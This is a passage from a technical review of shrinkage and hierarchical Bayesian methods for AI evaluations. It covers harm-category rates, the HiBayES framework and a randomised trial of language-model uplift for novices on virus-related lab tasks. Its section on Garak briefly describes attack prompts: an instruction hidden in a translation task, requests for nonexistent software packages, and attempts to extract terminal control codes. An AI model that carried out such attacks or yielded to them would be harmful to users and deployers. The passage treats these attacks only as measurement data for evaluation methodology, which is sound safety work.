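Shrinkage matters much less when the groups are large and the evaluator wants only their average. Longjohn and colleagues applied a beta–binomial hierarchical model to 16 image models on 19 tasks, each with between 711 and 73,728 test images. For the best model, the hierarchical model and a bootstrap both gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, with intervals of 67.7–68.2% and 67.8–68.1% respectively. Such close agreement is expected because tasks this large need little shrinkage. An accuracy of 68% on 711 images has a standard error of 1.75 points, so if the tasks' true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points, even the smallest task's own data would get a weight of 0.97 in its estimate.

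The hierarchical model did not make it easier to detect differences between models either. Its interval for the gap between the two best models ran from −0.3 to 0.9 points, while the bootstrap's ran from −0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had no individual test results, so they simulated data to match the published accuracies. The comparison therefore shows that the methods agree, but not which is closer to the truth.

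A fitted prior helps more when the evaluator has to extrapolate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates how often a model succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, or in at least one of them, from fewer than k trials. It treats each task as a group and fits a beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the tasks' success probabilities. The data cover 104 model-benchmark pairs in mathematics and science, with 80 trials per task. Estimates from all 80 trials serve as the reference.

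Putting each task's raw success rate into the formula fails badly here. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 90% of attempts. Its chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.2%. But it has a 59% chance of succeeding in all of the first five trials, and using the raw rate of 100% would then mean predicting that it never fails. The fitted distribution allows for a true rate below 100% even when the model has not yet failed at a task.

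With five trials per task and a target of 60 attempts, the fitted distribution reduced the mean absolute error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one collection of mathematics tests and from 14.8 to 6.6 on another. On a science benchmark with 3,600 questions, where each fit used far more tasks, the error fell from 13.7 to 1.4 points. Once the number of trials reached the number of attempts in the target, an unbiased formula that uses only the observed trials beat the fitted distribution on all three collections, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

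The same extrapolation is needed when an attacker can repeat a request. A prompt with a 2% chance of a harmful response per attempt has a 70% chance of producing at least one in 60 attempts, but if five sampled responses are all harmless, the raw estimate is zero. Tironi and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks and scored averages over whole benchmarks. They did not test whether a fitted distribution would identify the few prompts on which a model is unusually vulnerable.

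### Related prompts in attack tests

Of these experiments, the one in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* is closest to a safety evaluation. It tested two models, Mamba and Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters, against four attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. One attack hides an instruction in a translation task, and another tries to make the model write code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Each attack had between 36 and 64 prompts, many of them variations on one another.

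The method clusters prompts with similar meanings and gives every prompt in a cluster the same success probability, which is complete pooling within each cluster. It then averages the clusters with equal weight. Each cluster has its own flat prior, so the method does not pull clusters toward a fitted common centre. On held-out prompts, the mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than in analyses without clusters.

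Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. An evaluator who made this mistake would shrink too little, as in the earlier example of prompts built from templates. The HarmBench prompts are also somewhat clustered. On a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and values near 1 mean strong clusters, the three HarmBench subsets score between 0.61 and 0.66, and the Garak attacks score between 0.73 and 0.88.

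Clustering can also change which model looks safer. In an attack that tries to obtain terminal control codes, the raw success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With automatic clusters they were 26% and 24%. With human-labelled clusters they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Part of the change comes from measuring something different, since a cluster of many similar prompts counts no more than a single unusual prompt.

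For Mamba, the interval was 24–28% with automatic clusters, while both ends rounded to 20% with human-labelled clusters. The automatic method averages over the plausible numbers of clusters, so its interval includes some of the uncertainty about how to group the prompts, whereas the interval based on human labels takes the grouping as given. Clustering improves predictions for the held-out prompts, but these come from the same four attacks, so they cannot show whether the original ten-point gap between the models would appear in a wider set of attacks.

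### What the studies scored

When these studies measured error, they nearly always averaged it over groups, prompts or tasks. The table shows what each study reports about single groups and about detecting real differences.

| Study | Main score | Results for single groups | Detection of a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Squared error, averaged over groups | Plots for four benchmarks, no worst-group figure | No |
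| Herlihy and colleagues | Absolute error, averaged over all, small and large groups | Estimates from one sample, no worst-group error | Yes, with separate tests |
| Khodak and colleagues | Absolute error, averaged over all, small and large groups | Gains and losses by state, not by demographic group | No |
| Longjohn and colleagues | Agreement between two methods | No | One constructed example |
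| *Correcting Prompt Dependence* | Error on held-out prompts | No | Compares two models, true difference unknown |
| Tironi and colleagues | Absolute error in benchmark-level metrics | No | No |

In the first section's example with one category at 8%, shrinkage reduced the total error but increased the error for that category. Researchers who measured only the average error would count this as a success.

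Three of the studies split the results by group size, which shows that small groups gain most on average. This does not solve the problem, because a small group with an unusual rate is still averaged with many ordinary ones. The rarest groups, which shrinkage affects most, may also be missing from the score, because researchers need plenty of data to establish a group's true rate. Khodak and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data. Fogliato and colleagues, in their experiment with equal group sizes, dropped every group with fewer than four times as many questions as they wanted to sample.

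Herlihy and colleagues tested whether groups differ, but without shrinkage. They used F-tests to compare the fit of two ordinary regressions, one with terms for race, gender and age and one without. They found differences in accuracy, in the false positive rate and in how often the model selected patients for extra care, but not in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients whom the model missed. They attribute this last result to small samples and do not conclude that the groups are equal. In the constructed example from Longjohn and colleagues, described in the previous section, the hierarchical model detected the better of two models only when the prior already favoured the better one. None of these results shows that shrinkage makes a real difference between groups easier to detect.

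An evaluator can remove some of the noise without pulling the groups' estimates together. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the evaluator has reliable labels for a random subset of prompts and a cheap signal, such as a language-model judge's score, for all of them. If the labelled prompts in a category happen to have higher judge scores than the category as a whole, the method lowers the category's estimate in proportion to the difference. A judge that is too harsh does not distort the estimate, because its bias shifts both averages equally and cancels out. When the groups are separate categories, the method uses only a category's own prompts, so the estimate for a dangerous category does not move toward the others.

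The variance falls by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the share of prompts with reliable labels and R² is the share of the variation in those labels that the cheap signals explain. If people label a tenth of the prompts and R² is 0.5, the factor is 1.8, about the same reduction as from collecting 80% more labels. Zhang and colleagues report gains between 2.7 and 11 on eight accuracy benchmarks. The method helps when labels are scarce, but the factor is 1 when every prompt already has a reliable label, so the variance does not fall for a category with only 22 prompts, all of them labelled.

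## When shrinkage hides an effect confined to one group

An isolated effect is a difference confined to one or a few groups. To detect one, an evaluator needs to know when shrinkage increases the error for the group that differs, and by how much.

### The condition for a single group

Write B for the weight on the centre, so that B = 1 − w, v for a group's sampling variance, and d for the true distance between that group and the centre. The earlier derivation averaged over all groups, so its bias term contained the between-group variance τ², which is the average of d². For one particular group, the bias term contains the group's own d². The raw estimate has an expected squared error of v, and the shrunken estimate has

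(1 − B)²v + B²d².

Shrinkage improves this group's estimate only if the second quantity is smaller than v. Subtracting (1 − B)²v from both sides gives B²d² < vB(2 − B), and dividing by B² gives

d² < v(2 − B)/B.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* derives an equivalent condition. Under full shrinkage (B = 1), the condition becomes d² < v, which is the limit of one standard error from the first section. The limit rises to 1.7 standard errors when B is 0.5 and to 4.4 when B is 0.1. Light shrinkage therefore seldom harms a group, but it also removes little noise.

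Suppose every group has the same sampling variance and the evaluator uses the weight that minimises the average error. Then B = v/(v + τ²), and the condition for shrinkage to improve a group's estimate simplifies to d² < v + 2τ². If one of k groups differs and the rest are equal, d² is (k − 1)τ² however large the difference is. With 20 groups, shrinkage therefore worsens the unusual group's estimate when that group differs from the others by more than about 1.1 standard errors. This means that minimising the average error worsens the estimate of almost any isolated effect large enough to notice.

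### The 6% category

The running example has 20 harm categories, 19 with a true rate of 2% and one with a true rate of 6%. The centre is 2.2% and the weight on each category's own data is 0.26, so B is 0.74. Suppose the evaluator holds the centre and the weight fixed.

The 6% category is 3.8 points from the centre, and its raw estimate has a sampling variance of 6 × 94/100 = 5.64 squared points. After shrinkage, noise adds 0.26² × 5.64 = 0.38 to the expected squared error and bias adds (0.74 × 3.8)² = 7.91, so the error rises by 47%, from 5.64 to 8.29. For each of the other 19 categories, it falls from 1.96 to 0.15. The average over all 20 falls by 74%, from 2.14 to 0.56, and nearly three quarters of the remaining error comes from the dangerous category.

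Shrinkage raises the typical error for that category only from 2.4 to 2.9 points, but the shrunken estimate is nearly always too low. The raw estimate falls above 6% about as often as below it. The shrunken estimate reaches 6% only if the category produces at least 17 harmful responses, which would happen in about one run in 10,000. Over many repeated runs, the average of the raw rates would approach 6%, while the average of the shrunken rates would approach 3.2%.

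Estimates of higher rates are also noisier, so the condition is slightly more lenient for dangerous categories than for safe ones. With the same centre and weight, shrinkage worsens the estimate for any category with a true rate above about 5.1% or below about 0.9%, and it makes a very safe category look more dangerous than it is.

More prompts reduce the error, but the shrunken estimate is still worse than the raw one for the 6% category. With 400 prompts per category, the best average weight on a category's own data rises to 0.59. The typical error for the 6% category is then 1.2 points for the raw estimate and 1.7 for the shrunken one, so shrinkage more than doubles the squared error.

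### How bad it can get

Textbook simulations show the same pattern when the James–Stein formula sets the weight from the data. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses ten true values, nine of them within two standard errors of the centre and the tenth four standard errors away. Over 1,000 simulations, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine values near the centre, but it raised the outlier's squared error from 1.08 to 2.04.

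A simulation in *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* resembles a table of harm categories more closely, because each group's estimate is a success rate from a limited number of attempts. The groups are 18 baseball players with 90 attempts each to hit the ball, and their true rates are their averages over the rest of the 1970 season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 39%, but it made the estimates worse for four players, the two with the highest true rates and the two with the lowest. Roberto Clemente had the highest true rate, 34.6%, and shrinkage raised his typical error from 4.9 to 7.7 percentage points. His shrunken estimate was below his true rate in all 1,000 runs of the simulation.

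The possible harm grows with the number of groups. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reports that the James–Stein rule can raise one group's expected squared error to as much as k/4 times that of its raw estimate. For a rough derivation of this figure, suppose k − 1 groups lie at the centre and one lies d standard errors away. The sum S in the James–Stein formula is then about k + d², so the weight on the centre is about k/(k + d²) and the squared bias is about k²d²/(k + d²)². This is largest when d² = k, where it equals k/4.

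With 20 categories, the worst case is a fivefold increase, which occurs when a category lies about 4.5 standard errors from the centre. A category farther out is affected less, because it raises S enough to weaken the shrinkage for every group. The effects most at risk are therefore those that are clearly real but not enormous. Ordinary categories near the centre make the problem worse, because each one increases the shrinkage.

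### A subgroup in which the drug does not work

Clinical trials provide a controlled test with many groups and one isolated effect. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000-patient trials of a cancer drug, modelled on GALLIUM, a real lymphoma trial. They used ten characteristics to divide the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups, each containing between 15% and 80% of the patients.

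The outcome was a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events such as disease progression occur with and without the drug. A ratio of 1 means no effect and a lower ratio means benefit. In one scenario, the true ratio was 1.00 in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients, 0.53 in the two other subgroups defined by the same characteristic, and 0.68 in all remaining subgroups. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials and compared raw estimates with six versions of hierarchical Bayesian shrinkage, three that modelled one characteristic at a time and three that modelled all ten together. The table gives errors on the logarithmic scale, where no effect is 0 and negative errors make the drug look better than it is.

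| | Raw estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup in which the drug does not work** | | |
| Ranked worst | 51% of trials | 63% to 67% |
| Average error | 0.00 | −0.09 to −0.24 |
| Typical error | 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 73% to 93% |
| **Whichever subgroup looked worst** | | |
| Average error | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.11 |
| Typical error | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
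| Coverage of 95% intervals | 81% | 89% to 93% |

Shrinkage identified the right subgroup more often but estimated its effect less accurately. Average errors of −0.09 and −0.24 correspond to hazard ratios of 0.91 and 0.79, so a drug with no effect would appear to slow the disease by 9% to 21%. The version that most often ranked the subgroup worst, in 67% of trials, also had one of the largest average errors, −0.22. Coverage was lowest, at 73% to 81%, in the versions that modelled all ten characteristics together, even though these used a heavy-tailed prior, which is meant to shrink large effects only slightly.

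Averaged over the 25 subgroups, the typical error fell from 0.23 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

A second simulation by Wolbers and colleagues, with a continuous outcome and 15 subgroups, had similar results. The drug had an effect of 0.06 in one subgroup and at least 0.27 in the rest. Raw estimates ranked that subgroup worst in 70% of trials, shrinkage by one characteristic at a time in 77% to 79%, and joint shrinkage in 89% or 90%. All six versions of shrinkage again biased the subgroup's estimate toward benefit, by 0.03 to 0.11. The joint models did better partly because they adjusted for patient characteristics that predict the outcome with or without the drug. When the researchers made the same adjustment in the simpler models, those models ranked the subgroup worst in 87% to 89% of trials. Comparing the joint models with unadjusted raw estimates therefore overstates how much shrinkage improved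 the ranking.

### Why the ranking can improve while the estimate gets worse

If every group has the same weight, shrinkage multiplies each group's distance from the centre by the same number, so it cannot change how the groups rank. In the 20-category example, the 6% category alone has the highest rate in 57% of runs, with either raw or shrunken rates.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of groups when they differ in size. Suppose a category with 400 prompts has a raw rate of 6% and one with 25 prompts has a raw rate of 8% (two harmful responses), so the smaller category ranks first. With the same centre and between-group variance as before, the larger category's own data gets a weight of 0.59 and the smaller one's gets 0.08. The shrunken estimates are 4.4% and 2.7%, which puts the larger category first. If the larger category's true rate is 6%, the ranking has probably improved, even though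 the 4.4% estimate is too low.

Unequal subgroup sizes probably explain much of the better ranking in the first clinical simulation. The subgroup in which the drug failed contained 30% of the patients and had a typical raw error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the noisiest subgroup. Small subgroups could therefore look worst by chance in the raw estimates, but their estimates were shrunk the most. The versions that treated each characteristic separately could also shrink less where subgroups really differed, because they estimated a separate between-group variance for each characteristic.

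This improvement carries over to harm categories only if the dangerous category is one of the larger ones. HarmBench has 25 harassment prompts. If three of them produced harmful responses, the raw rate would be 12% and the shrunken estimate 3.0%. A category with 100 prompts and a raw rate of 6% would have a higher shrunken estimate, 3.2%. Shrinkage would then move a possibly dangerous small category down the ranking. If all categories were the same size and shrunk toward a single common centre, the ranking would not change.

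The results for whichever subgroup looked worst apply more widely. In the clinical simulation, the raw estimate for that subgroup was too pessimistic by 0.29 on average, which overstates the hazard ratio by about a third. This is the selection problem from the first section, where the highest raw rate is usually too high. In the 20-category example, the highest raw rate averages 6.6%, but the category with that rate has an average true rate of only 4.5%, because in more than a third of runs it is an ordinary category. Its shrunken estimate averages 3.3%, which is too low, but shrinkage still reduces the typical error from 2.8 percentage points to 2.1.

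The better estimate therefore depends on how the evaluator chose the category. If they decided before the test to examine cybercrime, and cybercrime is the 6% category, the raw estimate has a smaller typical error (2.4 points) than the shrunken one (2.9 points). If they scan the table and report the category at the top, the shrunken estimate is more accurate. Evaluators usually want to do both, so a table should show both estimates. Wolbers and colleagues recommend that trial reports show shrunken subgroup estimates next to the standard ones.

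### Limiting how far an estimate can move

In 1971, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise between raw and shrunken estimates. Their limited-translation estimator shrinks each raw estimate as usual but caps how far it can move. If the cap is one standard error, a group near the centre gets its usual shrunken estimate, while a group far from the centre gets its raw estimate moved one standard error inward. The bias therefore never exceeds the cap by much, however far the group is from the centre.

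In *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009) extend the method to groups with several measurements each. With a fixed weight, the expected squared error of ordinary shrinkage grows with the square of a group's distance from the centre, but with a cap it levels off. They also show that choosing a cap amounts to choosing what share of shrinkage's reduction in average error to give up, such as 10%, for this protection.

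In their 1975 paper, Efron and Morris applied the James–Stein estimator to 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. Capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors reduced the largest possible increase in one player's expected squared error from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 1.5, while keeping 80% of the average saving. One player, Clemente, had hit 40.0% and went on to hit 34.6%. The James–Stein estimate for him was 29.0%, and the capped estimate was 35.1%. Over all the players, the total squared error was 33% of that of the raw estimates with the cap and 29% without it.

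But the cap made the largest error worse. Thurman Munson had hit 17.8% of the time and went on to hit 31.6%. Shrinkage had raised his estimate to 24.4%, but the cap held it at 21.8%. The rule applies equally to unusual players and unlucky ones, so it leaves more of the noise in the estimates for both.

Harm rates are also proportions, so the method applies to them directly. In the 20-category example, one standard error at the overall rate of 2.2% is 1.47 percentage points. With shrinkage capped at that amount, a raw rate of 6% becomes 4.5% instead of 3.2%. The next table gives the expected squared errors, in squared percentage points, with the centre and weight fixed as before.

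| Estimate | Average of 20 categories | Each 2% category | The 6% category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.14 | 1.96 | 5.64 |
| Shrunken | 0.56 | 0.15 | 8.29 |
| Shrunken, capped at one standard error | 0.62 | 0.33 | 6.04 |

The cap loses about 4% of the average reduction in error, but it lowers the dangerous category's error from 47% above that of the raw estimate to 7% above. It also gives the evaluator more false leads from the ordinary categories. In 63% of runs, at least one of the 19 ordinary categories reaches a raw rate of 5% or more by chance, and a raw rate of 5% becomes 3.5% with the cap, compared with 2.9% without it.

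A cap of one standard error works less well for very small categories. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 2.9 points, and two harmful responses give a raw rate of 8%. The capped estimate is 5.1%, compared with 2.7% for ordinary shrinkage. A category with a true rate of 2% produces two or more harmful responses in about 9% of runs, so a capped estimate above 5% is weak evidence that the category is dangerous. A tighter limit on the bias would leave more of this noise in the estimate. Reducing both the bias and the noise requires more prompts in the small category.

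## When pooling reveals a small effect shared by all groups

Pooling can hide an isolated effect, but it makes a shared effect, meaning a difference of similar size in every group, easier to see. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 20 harm categories with 100 prompts each. Model A has a true harmful-response rate of 2% in every category, and model B has 3.5%. In a single category, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of √(1.96 + 3.38) = 2.3 points, so the effect is about two thirds of a standard error. In a typical run, model B looks worse in about 13 categories, ties in three and looks better in four. An evaluator who reads the table one category at a time would find no convincing difference between the models.

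The average of the 20 differences is still about 1.5 points, but its standard error is 2.3/√20, or about 0.5, so the effect is 2.9 standard errors from zero. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a single category.

The next table compares this shared effect with an isolated one, in which model B has a rate of 6% in one category and 2% in the other 19. All differences are in percentage points, and the shrunken estimates use the weight that minimises the average error.

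| | 1.5 points worse in all 20 categories | 4 points worse in one category |
|---|---|---|
| True average difference | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Chance of detecting the average difference | 83% | 7% |
| True difference in an affected category | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Its shrunken estimate, on average | 1.5 | 0.8 |

When all categories share the effect equally, the between-group variance of the differences is zero, and complete pooling gives the right answer for every category. If the effect is confined to one category, pooling moves that category's estimate most of the way to an average close to zero. An evaluator cannot reliably distinguish the two cases from the estimated variance, because the moment estimate is zero in roughly half of runs with the shared effect and about a third of runs with the isolated one.

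Averaging reduces only errors that differ from category to category. In Zhang's experiment with twelve judge instructions, the measured rate for GPT-4.1 changed by up to 2.1 points, more than the whole effect in this example. If the same judge scores both models, some of that error cancels. But a judge that is stricter about one model's writing style could create a difference in all 20 categories, and pooling would give this false effect a small standard error.

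### The average, each group and a new group

A shared effect can vary in size between groups. Suppose the difference between the models averages 1.5 points across categories, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator can then estimate the average effect, the effect in each tested category, or the effect in an untested category.

The average effect has a standard error of √((1 + 5.34)/20) = 0.56 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.6 points. Pooling over categories does not shrink this estimate, because it moves the category estimates toward the average.

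The estimated effects in the tested categories shrink toward the shared mean. The weight on a category's own data is 1/(1 + 5.34) = 0.16, so a raw difference of zero becomes 1.3 points and a raw difference of 5 becomes 2.1. The standard error of each estimate falls from 2.3 points to about 1.0. Most of the evidence for a difference in any one category comes from the other 19.

A new category has no data of its own, so its predicted effect is the average, 1.5 points. The 95% interval for that prediction runs from about −0.8 to 3.8 because it includes both the error in the average and the variation between categories. Testing more categories would shrink the interval for the average toward zero, but the interval for a new category would still extend about 2 points either side. The evaluator can therefore be confident that Model B is worse on average but unsure whether it is worse at a new kind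 of request.

### HiBayES

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, applies partial pooling to evaluations with several levels of grouping. Repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subdomain (often a single benchmark), and subdomains by domain, such as coding. Several language models usually answer the same questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that evaluators who average scores over the lower levels and then compare the averages with t-tests lose information about how scores vary at those levels.

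One of their worked examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. For language model i, domain j and benchmark k, the number of correct answers x out of n questions follows a multilevel logistic model:

x_ijk ~ Binomial(n_ijk, p_ijk)

logit(p_ijk) = μ + a_i + b_ij + c_ijk

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), converts a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. Here μ is the common centre, a_i is a language model's deviation from that centre, b_ij is a domain's deviation from its language model's level, and c_ijk is a benchmark's deviation from its domain's level. Each kind of deviation has a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation estimated from the data and a prior. Benchmark estimates move toward their domain's level, domain estimates toward their language model's level, and language-model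 estimates toward the common centre.

The benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 questions, the 95% intervals were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, a reasoning benchmark with 3,270 questions, they were 75–78% for Claude and 80–83% for GPT-4o. Separate t-tests also detected both differences (t = 6.0 and t = 5.2). With samples this large, the shrunken estimates were close to the raw ones.

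Because this model also treats the language models as groups, it shrinks the overall difference between them. Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation of a_i a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, while the gap between rates of 2% and 3.5% is 0.58 on the logit scale. By a rough calculation, this prior would shrink an observed average difference of 1.5 percentage points between two models, each tested on 2,000 prompts, to about 0.6. The shared effect that pooling over categories reveals would then be harder to detect. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the difference between the models its own term with a wide prior and pooling only over the categories.

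### Fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider t-tests unreliable. On the institute's website, they add that it can reduce the data, and possibly the money, an evaluation needs. Both would be useful for expensive agent tests, but none of the three worked examples includes a check of small-sample estimates against a known answer.

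A calculation based on another example shows how much the claim depends on the prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The hierarchical estimates were also 47% and 84%, because thousands of answers outweighed the prior, again a half-normal with scale 0.1, which strongly favoured small differences between domains. If Claude had answered only 20 questions in each domain, with 9 correct in coding and 17 in reasoning, the same model and prior would give both domains an estimate of about 64%. The estimated gap would be roughly two points, although the raw gap would be 40. These estimates would be stable, in the sense that a few more correct answers would hardly change them, but they would be badly wrong.

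The claim is more plausible when the evaluator wants to estimate something that many small groups share. In the third example, Luettgau and colleagues tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, to learn whether more reasoning effort improves performance. They ran about ten attempts per task and model, which reveal little about one task, particularly since the models usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. But a statistical model with partial pooling across tasks let them estimate the effect of reasoning effort from thousands of the 11,650 observations in the full dataset. They found that more effort helped o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at all three levels of difficulty. It also helped o1, a larger OpenAI model, on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for hard tasks included zero.

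*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the framework to test for another shared effect, whether ending an evaluation early changes its result. For each test configuration, it compares scores from a full run of 2,000 trials with scores from only the trials before the stopping point. A hierarchical model then combines the configurations into one estimate of the effect of stopping early. Pooling suits this question if early stopping has a similar effect in every configuration. However, the method also uses shrinkage to draw conclusions about configurations whose own data are inconclusive. If early stopping distorted the result in only one configuration, pooling it with the others could hide the distortion.

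### The biology uplift trial

A randomised laboratory trial of AI assistance is the most direct safety example of an effect that appears, if at all, only after pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do practical work related to producing a virus. Researchers call such help uplift. The trial enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks with harmless materials.

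The researchers preregistered one main outcome, completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The table gives success rates and their ratios, where a ratio above 1 favours the group with language models. The P values come from one-sided tests and are not adjusted for the number of tasks.

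| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
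| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |

No individual task gives a significant result, but four of the five ratios are above 1, which is what a small shared effect would tend to produce. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks together. In outline, for person i and task t,

logit(p_it) = α_t + β_t L_i + u_i

where α_t reflects how easy the task is, L_i is 1 for people with language models and 0 for the others, and u_i is the person's general skill. The effects β_t vary around a common average, so each task's estimate moves toward that average. The skill term is necessary because the same people attempted all five tasks, so their results are related.

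The pooled model estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. This is a prediction for new people and a new task drawn from the same hypothetical population as the five tested tasks, not the average over those five or a result for any one of them.

For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69–2.35), with a 77.8% probability that it is above 1. The raw ratio was 0.79, but it is very noisy because only nine people completed all three tasks. The model instead estimates the chance of completing the sequence from the results on separate tasks. The change from apparent harm to apparent benefit comes from the assumptions that link the tasks.

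### Whether the tasks share an effect

Hong and colleagues also fitted versions of their model that estimated each task's effect separately. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent across the models they tried, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. In the simpler versions without a skill term, partial pooling reduced the effective number of parameters from 10.0 to 7.2, a rough indication of how much each task's estimate drew on data from the others. Cross-validation scores, which measure how well a model predicts held-out results, barely differed between the main hierarchical model and its unpooled counterpart (−309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better), so there is little reason to prefer one set of task estimates over the other.

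The raw results do not show whether the tasks share the same effect. If the tasks are treated as separate trials, their effects on the logit scale differ slightly less than expected from noise alone, so a moment estimate of the between-task variance is zero. Accepting that estimate would mean assigning every task the same effect, including molecular cloning, where the people with language models did worse. But with only five tasks, the estimate could be zero even if the true effects differ.

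The participants' chat logs also suggest that cloning is different. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for cloning. If language models help with the other tasks but not with cloning, partial pooling could reveal the shared benefit, but it would overstate the benefit for cloning. It would probably overstate the benefit for the core sequence too, since nobody can complete that sequence without succeeding at cloning.

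The five tasks also don't test the shared effect independently. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so help with the first would raise success at the second even if the models gave no useful advice about producing a virus. Chance differences between the two groups also affect every task. For example, 12 people in the language-model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the other group. The skill term lets the interval reflect this uncertainty, but more tasks with the same 153 people would not remove it.

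### What the trial supports

The pooled result is weak evidence of a modest benefit. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 14.5% probability that language models make no difference or reduce success on a typical task. The upper limit of 2.62 is evidence against a very large effect on a typical task, but individual tasks could still have one, such as RNA quantification, where the raw interval reaches 4.43.

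Another analysis supports the same conclusion without pooling the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into procedural steps and estimated, separately for each task, the probability that people with language models got further. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. People with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Still, the analysis uses information that a pass-or-fail result discards, and its results make it less likely that the pooled estimate is only a product of its assumptions.

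The non-significant main outcome is poor evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial of the core sequence alone would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the modelled ratio of 1.32. The actual trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and contributed to the trial. Pooling is attractive because it uses results that an affordable trial has already produced.

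METR reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a large uplift, from a 12% completion rate without language models to 27% with them, so it is reasonable to lower the estimates, though not to zero. The result also comes from mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced, and from novices with four hours of training in using them. METR notes that people may need longer to learn to use the models well, so a trial like this could understate the models' effect outside the laboratory.

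The most serious weakness of the 1.42 estimate is that the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing that the main outcome had too few successes to be informative. They say this openly, and the choice was sensible, but they could reasonably have made others, such as leaving out micropipetting, which is a preparatory skill, or analysing only the core tasks. A future trial could specify the pooled model in advance and include more tasks to better estimate how much the effect varies between them.

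## Estimating an effect and deciding that one exists

After estimating the effect in each harm category, an evaluator must still decide which categories to investigate. Shrinkage is designed to reduce squared error, which is the same whether an estimate is one point too low or one point too high. But an estimate that is too high can cause a false alarm, which wastes prompts and staff time, while one that is too low can cause the evaluator to miss a harmful category, which may let a dangerous model into use. Even the most accurate estimates can therefore lead the evaluator to investigate the wrong categories if they are compared with the wrong threshold.

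### A fixed threshold on shrunken rates

Suppose the evaluator investigates every category whose raw rate exceeds 4%. In the running example, with 100 prompts per category, that means at least five harmful responses. The category with a true rate of 6% reaches this threshold in 72% of runs. Each of the 19 categories with a true rate of 2% reaches it in about 5% of runs, so the evaluator should expect about one false alarm per run.

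The evaluator could instead apply the same rule to shrunken rates from the beta–binomial formula, with a = 6.2 and b = 275.8. After x harmful responses the estimate is (x + 6.2)/382, which exceeds 4% only if x is at least ten. The rule detects the 6% category in 8% of runs, and false alarms fall to about one in 1,500 runs.

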